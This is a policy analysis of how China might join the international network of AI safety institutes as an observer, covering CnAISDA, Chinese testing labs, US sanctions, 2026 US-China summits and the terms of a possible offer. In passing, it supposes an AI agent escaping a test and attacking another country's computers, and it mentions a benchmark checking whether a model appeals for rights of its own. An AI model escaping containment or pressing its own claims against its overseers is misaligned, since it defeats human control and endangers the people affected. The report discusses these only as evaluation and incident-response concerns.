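China has no single counterpart to UK AISI, so it is unclear which institution would supply a team to help the Network score answers in Mandarin. China's main testers include a state-backed laboratory that also builds models, a ministry think tank and a city institute. CnAISDA, the association that presents itself abroad as China's AI safety institute, has shown no sign of testing models itself.

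### CnAISDA

CnAISDA made its debut in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul meetings. The fullest account of it is by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study that drew on dozens of interviews. They concluded that the association's main job was to represent China in talks with foreign institutes, and that it would also advise the government at home. It has eight founding institutions:

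- Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which do academic research;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also develop AI models;
- two bodies that belong to the industry ministry: CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and CCID, the China Center for Information Industry Development.

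Tsinghua is the centre of the group. The association uses a Tsinghua address and telephone number, and its best-known figures work there, including Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who also works at Tsinghua, wrote that the association had been "established with government support". Singer and colleagues found this credible but could not tell which part of the government had given the support. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article by the same three researchers in AI Frontiers, reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, has since publicly confirmed the support. The researchers still called the relationship ambiguous. At the Paris summit, the government had its own delegation, led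 by a vice premier, while the research institutions set up the association, according to Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*.

Singer and colleagues saw no sign of dedicated staff, research teams or a budget. The British institute, by comparison, had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The three researchers found no staff or budget later in 2025 either.

The association has since become more active. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door evening on testing and standards for frontier AI during Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, all of them Network member countries. Yao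 described his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation. The other speakers also came from the association's member institutions, and participants discussed what role AI safety institutes should have. The organisers' account does not mention the association having its own testing team.

A loose structure need not disqualify CnAISDA, since Canada and France, both Network members, also spread the work of their institutes among existing organisations.

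### The institutions that test models

**The Shanghai AI Laboratory** has the strongest technical record. It runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform with hundreds of benchmarks, and produced SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests that covers requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, published a framework for managing risks from frontier models, with test results for Chinese and foreign models. They ran the tests with Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. The laboratory could therefore repeat a cyber test like the Network's 2025 one with little preparation.

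The laboratory also trains its own models, such as the InternLM series. Paul Triolo, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), thinks this gives its staff skills that outside testers cannot easily acquire. He also sees a conflict of interest, because the laboratory develops models, receives state support, operates commercially and might evaluate its competitors. He found little public evidence that it can require companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over models before release. The British and American institutes also rely largely on voluntary access, but they don't compete with the companies they ask.

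Because the laboratory trains models, sending it a secret test set could spoil the test even if the Chinese government never saw the questions.

**CAICT** is a think tank inside the industry ministry, and its tests are closer to what Chinese regulators require. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes CAICT's Fangsheng platform, which checks models' answers for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". One of its benchmarks also appears to test whether a model appeals for rights of its own. CAICT has a leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry group under the ministry's guidance. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a first batch of safety and security assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. This work gives it regular contact with Chinese developers,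 though mainly as a service provider.

**The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance**, which Zeng Yi directs, is a municipal body outside CnAISDA, although Zeng's academic institute is a member. In February 2026 his group published *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026), a test suite covering the autonomy of AI agents and catastrophic risks, among other things. The group tested more than twenty leading models and reported widespread weaknesses. It also released the benchmark, so Network members can already inspect and run it.

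Singer and colleagues cautioned that the quality of evaluations by CnAISDA's members was sometimes unclear. Observers also disagree about how far Chinese testers share the Network's concerns. Triolo came back from Shanghai impressed by how much their thinking on loss of control and misuse had changed in a year. Alvin Graylin, writing in the same collection, reported that people close to the regulators still understood "safety" mainly as security and control of information, and paid little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. Both accounts could be right if research institutes have moved faster than regulators. In that case a research institute would be a better partner for the Network than the ministry's think tank.

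### Listings and sanctions

In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations that the government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) states that BAAI had developed large AI models for defence purposes and sought American items to support China's military modernisation. Anyone sending it goods, software or technology covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which the Bureau will refuse by default.

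BAAI described itself as a private non-profit research institution and called its addition to the US Entity List baseless, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). Cheng (2025) reports in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* that BAAI also said its research was publicly accessible. The listing will be hard to reverse, because the committee of government departments that decides on listings can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

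The Entity List does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers notes that the limits are unclear on a technical subject such as AI and that a listing is sure to discourage such contact. This is a particular problem for US CAISI because it belongs to the department that listed BAAI.

A CAICT laboratory was one of the laboratories the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relied on to check that radio equipment met American rules. The FCC's *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) ended this recognition in February 2026 because the Chinese state owns the laboratory. The order does not restrict CAICT's work on AI, but it would be awkward for American officials to accept CAICT's AI tests after their government had rejected its radio tests.

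CCID raises another concern because it says its work includes testing services for the military industry and helping to turn military-civilian innovations into products. Singer and colleagues found little connection between CCID and AI, and suggested that it might have joined to coordinate the group or to represent industrial development.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is not among the twelve organisations in the rule that listed BAAI. The Bureau made no additions to the Entity List between October 2025 and late June 2026, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). Members would still have to check every current list before inviting the laboratory, because the Bureau has added organisations in other rules.

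### Comparing the possible holders

| | A ministry | CnAISDA | A single institute or scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it speak for China? | Yes, within its own field | It claims to, with government support, but its powers are unclear | No |
| Can it carry out tests? | Through institutes under it | Through some of its members | Institutes can; a scientist needs an institute's staff and computers |
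| Can it keep a confidence? | Not from its own government | Poorly, since papers would pass among eight institutions | Better, if a small named team holds the papers |
| Can it pass security screening? | As a foreign government, so only for open or diplomatic meetings | Doubtful in Washington while BAAI belongs to it | Depends on the institute and the person |

If members wanted a ministry to hold the seat, several could do so. The science ministry sent a vice minister to Bletchley, the industry ministry oversees CAICT and CCID, the Cyberspace Administration helps regulate generative AI, and the planning commission has vouched for CnAISDA. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China when it joined WAICO, the new intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai. Any of these ministries could make promises that a research institute could not, but members such as the United States would then have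 an official of a rival government in their meetings.

With CnAISDA, foreigners do not have to choose between ministries, or between Beijing and Shanghai. Its influence at home is harder to judge. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance in December 2024. Companies renewed those commitments under CnAISDA's name in July 2025, but DeepSeek was not among them. An assurance from CnAISDA therefore might not commit the companies whose models members most want to understand.

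Individual institutes are best placed to test models, and members could screen them one at a time. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, but another member might reject the same institute. If the Network admitted observers by consensus, the strictest member would in effect set the standard for all ten.

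A combined arrangement would probably work best, with CnAISDA holding the seat and naming one member institution for each project. The Network would screen that institution and its staff. The Shanghai AI Laboratory would be the obvious choice for a repeat of the cyber puzzles, and a university group with no models to sell could score answers in Mandarin. BAAI could stay in the association without receiving the Network's papers, although the association would have difficulty enforcing that because it has no staff of its own.

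### The objection about state access

Any organisation that held the seat would face the most general objection, that no Chinese institution could refuse its government's demands for information. Critics usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. DigiChina observed that all of CnAISDA's members are subject to state supervision, whatever their legal form.

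The FCC's rule applies the same reasoning to laboratories. Under it, a government controls a laboratory if it owns at least 10% of it, has the power "(whether or not exercised)" to decide important matters there, or supervises or mostly finances its activities. CAICT's laboratory called the decision political and replied that it followed the international quality standard for testing and had never had a breach of client trust or a security incident. In its order, the FCC did not accuse the laboratory of leaking anything. It relied on state ownership, which the laboratory had confirmed, so the laboratory's clean record did not affect the decision.

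Having a Western partner might not help a Chinese organisation either. When the FCC opened its cases in September 2025, two of the eleven laboratories involved carried the names of foreign testing companies, UL of the United States and TÜV Rheinland of Germany.

The objection is strong because it applies even if everyone acts in good faith. Yao or Xue could sincerely promise secrecy and be unable to keep that promise, and the Network would probably never find out. A confidentiality agreement would be as hard to enforce as the nuclear regulators' protocol.

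However, a similar objection applies to existing members. Most of them take part through government bodies, and a British evaluator who found a model unusually good at breaking into computer networks would presumably be expected to tell other parts of the British state. Members accept this because they trust, or at least tolerate, one another's governments. They do not trust the Chinese government in the same way, so no degree of independence for a Chinese institute would fully satisfy them.

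### Sharing only what could be made public

Supporters of a Chinese seat can accept the objection that the observer might pass material to a ministry, and design the status around it. Members would give the observer only material they would be content to see on a public website the next day, so it would matter little if a ministry received it.

This rule would exclude secret test material and unpublished results on named models, but members could still share clean drafts of most guidance, agreed work plans, cleared slides and the final settings for a test on public tasks.

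The seat's remaining benefits are mainly a chance to comment before a text is final, a regular opportunity to question the people who wrote it, and a known contact on each side. The information itself would be worth little. US CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, appeared 22 days after the Chinese company released the model, and its finding that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of an American model from February is public. An observer that received such a report early would gain a few weeks at most.

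Members would also get little secret information in return. A Chinese observer bound by the same rule could offer its benchmarks, risk framework and results on open models, much of which Chinese institutes already publish. This may not be worth a political quarrel, though dozens of organisations have taken observer seats at the ICH that guarantee little beyond attendance, presumably for the meetings and the chance of a place in a working group.

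The rule would also change which organisation looks best for the seat. If the observer received nothing secret, its ability to keep secrets would hardly matter, and members could choose the institution with the best testers. Legal restrictions would still apply, so an American official would need legal advice before sending BAAI a draft, even one due for publication.

### Scientists invited as individuals

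The Network can already invite Chinese scientists to a particular session without giving them any formal status, as the hosts did in San Francisco in 2024. Chinese scientists also work with foreign colleagues outside the Network. Zeng Yi sat on the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that followed the Bletchley summit. In April 2026 Yao and Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), met Yoshua Bengio and other researchers at the Royal Society in London. AIR's Chinese-language notice, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), reports that they signed a joint statement warning that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

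Personal invitations are quick, and a host can simply not repeat one. They also let members choose people whose views and work they know.

An employer's listing can nevertheless affect a scientist individually. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* reports that in March 2026 Chinese scientific societies boycotted a leading AI conference that had barred certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing a US sanctions list. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* identifies the conference as NeurIPS, alongside which the Network met in San Diego, and adds that the organisers had also barred the scholars from reviewing papers. A BAAI researcher personally invited to a Network session might therefore still face obstacles at the conference held alongside it.

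Guests also have no right to be invited to the next meeting or to receive its papers, and they cannot send a colleague if they fall ill or change jobs. An observer organisation could expect regular invitations, prepare its comments with its own experts and propose topics in writing. It could also commit staff and computers to a project lasting several months. A repeat of the cyber test would need an institution that could still answer questions about the results after the people who ran the test had left.

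## What members and Beijing would have to agree to

The Network's ten members would first have to offer the seat, whichever Chinese organisation took it. They seem to decide by consensus, so one objection could stop the offer. But consensus usually means only that nobody objects, so a government that dislikes a proposal can let it pass without endorsing it. The United States, in particular, would have to choose not to object to a Chinese seat.

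One member's objection can delay formal status for years. In 2013 the Arctic Council, a forum of the eight states with Arctic territory, put off a final decision on making the EU an observer because Canada objected to the EU's ban on seal products. EU officials could follow the meetings, but a decade later the EU still had no formal status. The ban had little to do with the Council's work on the environment and shipping, and an American objection to China could just as easily come from a dispute over chips or Taiwan.

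### The American position in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In Washington they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) appears to reprint the American list of results, which calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and says both leaders agreed to use the term. China's Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and does not include any agreement on the name. Neither list mentions the Network, AI safety institutes or model testing.

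As the summit ended, Trump told reporters he did not want to share much. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he would "rather not integrate". He was talking about American AI in general, but officials deciding whether to object to a Chinese seat would probably take these remarks as guidance.

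Six weeks later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded more open. He told a New York audience on 10 November that the two governments expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences. No senior American official has come closer in public to endorsing what a Chinese observer would do at the Network, which mainly produces best practices for evaluation. But Bessent was describing an exchange between two governments, in which Washington would choose what to share.

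The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November did not visibly carry this out, and none of the accounts cited here reports any exchange of testing methods. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. Trump said both sides favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks.

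On the trip, Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Network does not regulate anything, but an opponent could easily describe it as a step toward such regulation, especially if China joined.

Divisions within the American government also matter for the Network. Bessent has been the most visible American official in the AI talks with China, but US CAISI, which represents the United States in the Network, belongs to the Commerce Department. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Commerce restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent had earlier spoken of differences between his department and Commerce over chip restrictions, but he played them down after the summit, according to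 AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he called Chinese models that attackers use "dangerous" and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

An American official who wanted to admit a Chinese observer would therefore need approval from the White House as well as Commerce. The easiest argument to make to the White House would be that the observer would see only material about to be published, so admitting one would not "open up" anything.

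### The other nine members

None of the other members appears to have taken a public position on a Chinese seat, but their dealings with Beijing give some idea of where they might stand. France is probably the most open. It issued a joint declaration with China on AI and global governance in May 2024. The following February it hosted the Paris summit, where China signed the final statement but the United States and Britain did not. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming.

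Britain's position is harder to predict. It invited China to the Bletchley summit despite objections at home and now coordinates the Network, so it would probably handle any proposal on China's status. But its institute depends on voluntary access to American models and published its assessment of Kimi K3 jointly with the Americans. A British government would risk a lot by pushing for China's inclusion against Washington's wishes.

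Japan, South Korea and Australia are American allies that trade heavily with China, and their nuclear and financial regulators already meet with Chinese counterparts. The three countries might accept China as an observer if the United States did, but they are unlikely to act first. Canada's institute has supplied the clearest scheme for deciding which material an outsider could see, but the scheme is technical and does not commit Canada to a diplomatic position.

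Members that favour contact could first run a small test with a Chinese partner, outside the Network, and then report on it to the other members. This would give sceptical members an actual case to judge, as well as general arguments about trust.

### Beijing's case against small groups

China's government also has reasons to hesitate. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' development of AI and supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN. Sixteen Chinese scientific societies similarly rejected "exclusive 'small circles'" in April 2026, according to Xinhua. The societies do not speak for the government, but their parent association is closely tied to the Communist Party.

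The Network is small, and nearly all its members are American allies or close partners. China would be joining the kind of group it has criticised, with lower status than Kenya or Singapore.

Chinese diplomats prefer the UN because every state has a seat there. In July 2026 a Chinese envoy in Geneva welcomed a new UN-backed network of centres that train people in developing countries to use AI. He said work within the UN framework should ensure "equal participation", according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai is a founding member. China therefore does join technical AI networks when it can join at the start and on the same terms as everyone else.

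China has also built its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It proposed WAICO in July 2025, and governments signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later (China Daily, *Agreement on global AI organization signed*, 2026). Chinese state media present WAICO alongside UN resolutions as a way to supply "public goods" to poorer countries. Gong Ke, an engineer who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, described the aim as AI that benefits all humanity and denied that China was seeking competition with anyone (interview in Lin and Chen, *From digital to embodied intelligence*, 2026).

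So far, WAICO's stated purposes are mostly about development and access, which the Network hardly addresses, so the two could coexist. A government could send its evaluators to the Network for measurement and its development officials to WAICO for training and computing power.

Kenya, the Network's only African member, has reportedly also joined the Chinese-led WAICO. If so, it has kept its place in the Network despite joining, and it could carry ideas between the two bodies. There have also been reports that Washington would ask countries to choose between American and Chinese arrangements, but neither government's list of results from the September summit includes such a demand. If Washington did make it, Kenya would have more to lose than any other member, and a Chinese observer's seat would be almost impossible to agree.

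WAICO weakens Beijing's incentive to accept observer or associate status elsewhere, because a government that leads its own organisation may think it undignified to hold a lesser place in someone else's. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had sought the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations in July. With commentators taking this view, Beijing will want any offer to look like a request for its help.

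To get round this, each body could admit an observer from the other. The Network's coordinator could attend WAICO's meetings while a Chinese evaluator attended the Network's. Members would learn early whether WAICO planned to write its own testing standards, and Beijing could present the arrangement as an exchange. The United States would probably object to anything that seemed to recognise WAICO as the Network's equal.

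### Lesser seats China has accepted

China has nevertheless taken lower-ranking places in several international bodies outside AI, in addition to those at the OECD.

| Body | China's place | What it may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Council | Observer since 2013 | Attend meetings; contribute mainly in working groups; propose projects through a member state or an Indigenous organisation with a permanent seat | Recognise the Arctic states' sovereignty; respect Indigenous peoples' interests; confirm its interest every four years |
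| International Energy Agency | Association country since 2015 | Work with the agency on data, energy security and policy; attend some meetings | No vote, and no duty to hold emergency oil stocks as members do |
| Paris Club | Occasional participant | Join negotiations on a particular debtor country's loans | Consent of the permanent members and the debtor; good faith within that negotiation |

Observer status at the Arctic Council is the closest match to an observer's seat in the Network. China attended as an occasional guest for several years, and ministers twice put off decisions on new observers before admitting it. China accepted political as well as technical conditions, including other states' sovereignty over territory and waters in which it had a commercial interest. It also accepted that an observer normally may not contribute more money to a project than the Arctic states do, which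 limits its influence.

Observer status in the Arctic Council did not end suspicion of China. In 2018 China called itself a "near-Arctic state", and the American secretary of state publicly rejected the label the next year. But China remained an observer, and its scientists could still work in the Council's groups.

China was not eligible for full membership in two of these bodies. Only states with Arctic territory can join the Arctic Council, and only OECD members can join the International Energy Agency. Neither rule was aimed at China, and other countries gained the same status alongside it. The Arctic Council admitted India, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as observers on the same day as China, and Indonesia and Thailand became associated with the energy agency when China did.

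The Paris Club is an informal group of government lenders that negotiates debt relief with borrowing countries. China, one of the world's largest lenders, could probably become a permanent member if it accepted the club's practices, which include sharing information on loans and acting as a group. It has preferred to take part case by case in a club whose rules others wrote. In 2020 the G20 and the Paris Club agreed on a separate procedure for poor countries' debts, which China helped to design and in which it sits as an equal. China then took a leading part, co-chairing the committee of Zambia's creditors with France.

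For AI evaluation, this suggests that Beijing would be more likely to accept an observer's seat if the lower status followed from a general rule and other important countries held it too. India, which hosted the 2026 AI summit and is also outside the Network, would be an obvious candidate, as would Brazil. Beijing would find it much harder to accept an invitation made only to China, with special restrictions. Such an offer would resemble the places at the OECD that China has not taken up.

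Separating members from observers is difficult because the Network has no natural boundary like the Arctic coast. Its members could reserve full membership for governments that share unpublished test results under security agreements, and make other governments observers. That distinction would be real and would also apply to India and Brazil. It might also exclude some current members, so they would have to word it as a rule about which documents a government receives and let existing members keep their seats.

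### The terms of an offer

Members and Beijing would have to agree on at least seven points. Neither side has published demands, so the positions in the table are inferences from what each has said or accepted elsewhere.

| Point | Members would probably want | Beijing would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| Trial period | A short trial that ends unless they renew it | A trial for every new observer, or none |
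| Reciprocity | Chinese drafts, test results and a named technical contact | Equal treatment, and a say in the agenda |
| Confidentiality | Only material cleared for release | Protection for what Chinese institutes supply |
| Taiwan | Freedom to invite Taiwanese evaluators | No Taiwanese seat, or a name it accepts |
| Review | Power to narrow access as models improve | Stable rights, with reasons for any change |
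| Suspension | Immediate, without China's consent | A procedure, and notice |
| Membership | No promise | No permanent bar |

The most natural length for a trial period is one round of guidance, roughly a year. An observer could comment on a cleared draft, attend the meeting where members presented the final text and repeat one public test. Members could then judge whether its comments were useful and its results repeatable, which is easier than judging whether China is trustworthy. They should write down the criteria for success beforehand, as FATF did for China in 2005, so that no member could add a condition at the end.

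**Reciprocity.** Trading "equivalent" information would cause disputes, because there is no clear way to value a Chinese benchmark against a British draft. It would be simpler to exchange the same kind of material, such as a draft for a draft or one test's final settings for another's. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Observer status that limits what China sees is a way of guarding against it, so members would have to show that they applied the same limits to their own requests.

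Confidentiality would matter less to members than to the Chinese side if members shared only cleared material. Chinese institutes might worry that a member would use their results to justify sanctions. If a Chinese evaluator reported that a domestic model was good at breaking into computer networks, the US Commerce Department could cite the report when restricting the company that developed the model. The Network could limit the use of such results to its agreed work, as the nuclear regulators do. But the United States could not plausibly promise to ignore evidence of a threat, so Chinese institutes would probably submit only results they had already published.

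Taiwan set up its own AI evaluation centre in 2023, so its attendance could become an issue. Beijing might ask for a promise that Taiwan would never attend. Members should refuse, because such a promise would give an observer a veto over other guests. They could instead list participants by institution, with a note that the list implies nothing about sovereignty, and use "Chinese Taipei", as the ICH does, if a place name is needed. According to Xinhua, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, but Congress and other members would still notice any concession on the name.

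The most important detail of the review and suspension terms is what happens when members disagree, and neither of the following defaults would satisfy both the members and Beijing. If the status lapses each year unless all ten members agree to renew it, any one government can end it by objecting, so China's seat depends on American goodwill every year. If the status instead continues until all ten agree to end it, one member friendly to China can keep it in after a serious breach.

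A mixed rule would work better. The coordinator could stop sending documents as soon as any member alleged a breach, and the pause would end after perhaps 90 days unless most members voted to extend it. The observer would keep its place at open sessions during the pause. Members could review the list of documents separately, every six months, so that withdrawing a category of cyber material that had become dangerous would not look like a punishment. The same rules would have to cover any joint project, as Russia's continued place in the nuclear design programme shows.

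China could also walk out. In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington and cancelled several military meetings. The terms should therefore cover what happens to a joint test if the Chinese team leaves partway through, including whether the other teams may publish the test's results.

**Possible membership.** The members have not defined a route to membership for anyone, so they cannot promise China one. They could state that observer status neither leads to membership nor rules it out. Washington would concede little, and Beijing would avoid being formally marked as inferior, but China would lack the incentive that the prospect of membership gave it at FATF. If the members ever wrote general criteria for admission, they could apply them to observers too.

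Even if CnAISDA took the seat, members would want a short letter from a government department accepting these terms and confirming that the association had permission to take part.

### Whether a bilateral channel would make the seat unnecessary

The strongest practical argument against negotiating observer or associate status is that Washington and Beijing are already talking directly. The two countries have most of the world's leading AI developers. In a bilateral dialogue, each side controls what it shares. China gets the equality it asks for, and the United States avoids having to defend a Chinese seat in a group of its allies. If Bessent's exchange of testing practices takes place, China would receive much of what an observer would, and perhaps more, since two governments can discuss a specific danger in private.

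The direct channel is also better suited to emergencies. If an AI agent escaped from a test and attacked computers in the other country, officials would need to reach each other within hours, which an annual meeting of evaluators would not allow.

So far, however, the channel consists mostly of intentions. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The talks also depend heavily on two leaders. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A new president or a new quarrel over Taiwan could stop the talks, as happened with climate talks in 2022. An observer's seat in a network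 of ten governments would be somewhat harder for one government to end, although the United States could still block it.

A bilateral channel leaves out the other nine members too. Britain's institute has published far more about testing methods than its American counterpart, and Singapore has run most of the models in the Network's multilingual tests. Neither side in the dialogue can speak for Britain or Singapore. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin, who said all three leaders agreed that some areas of AI use need attention to prevent security threats. The other Network members, most of them American allies, had no part in that conversation and might reasonably want their own forum for putting questions to Chinese evaluators.

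The two arrangements would also serve different purposes. A warning is useful only if the person receiving it understands it. If an American official told Beijing that a model had "expert-level" cyber ability, the Chinese side would need to know which tasks it had attempted, how many times and with what tools. The Network writes common definitions and reporting methods for tests, which would give both governments the same vocabulary. The governments could also use them to help decide which incidents are serious enough for the channel.

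China could learn the vocabulary from the published guidance, so this reasoning supports only a modest seat. The dialogue could also make that seat easier to obtain, because an American government that was exchanging testing practices with Beijing would find it awkward to argue that showing a Chinese observer a cleared draft was dangerous. If the exchange never happens, Washington's objection will be much harder to overcome, and a Chinese invitation to the Network would probably have to wait for a different president or a serious accident.
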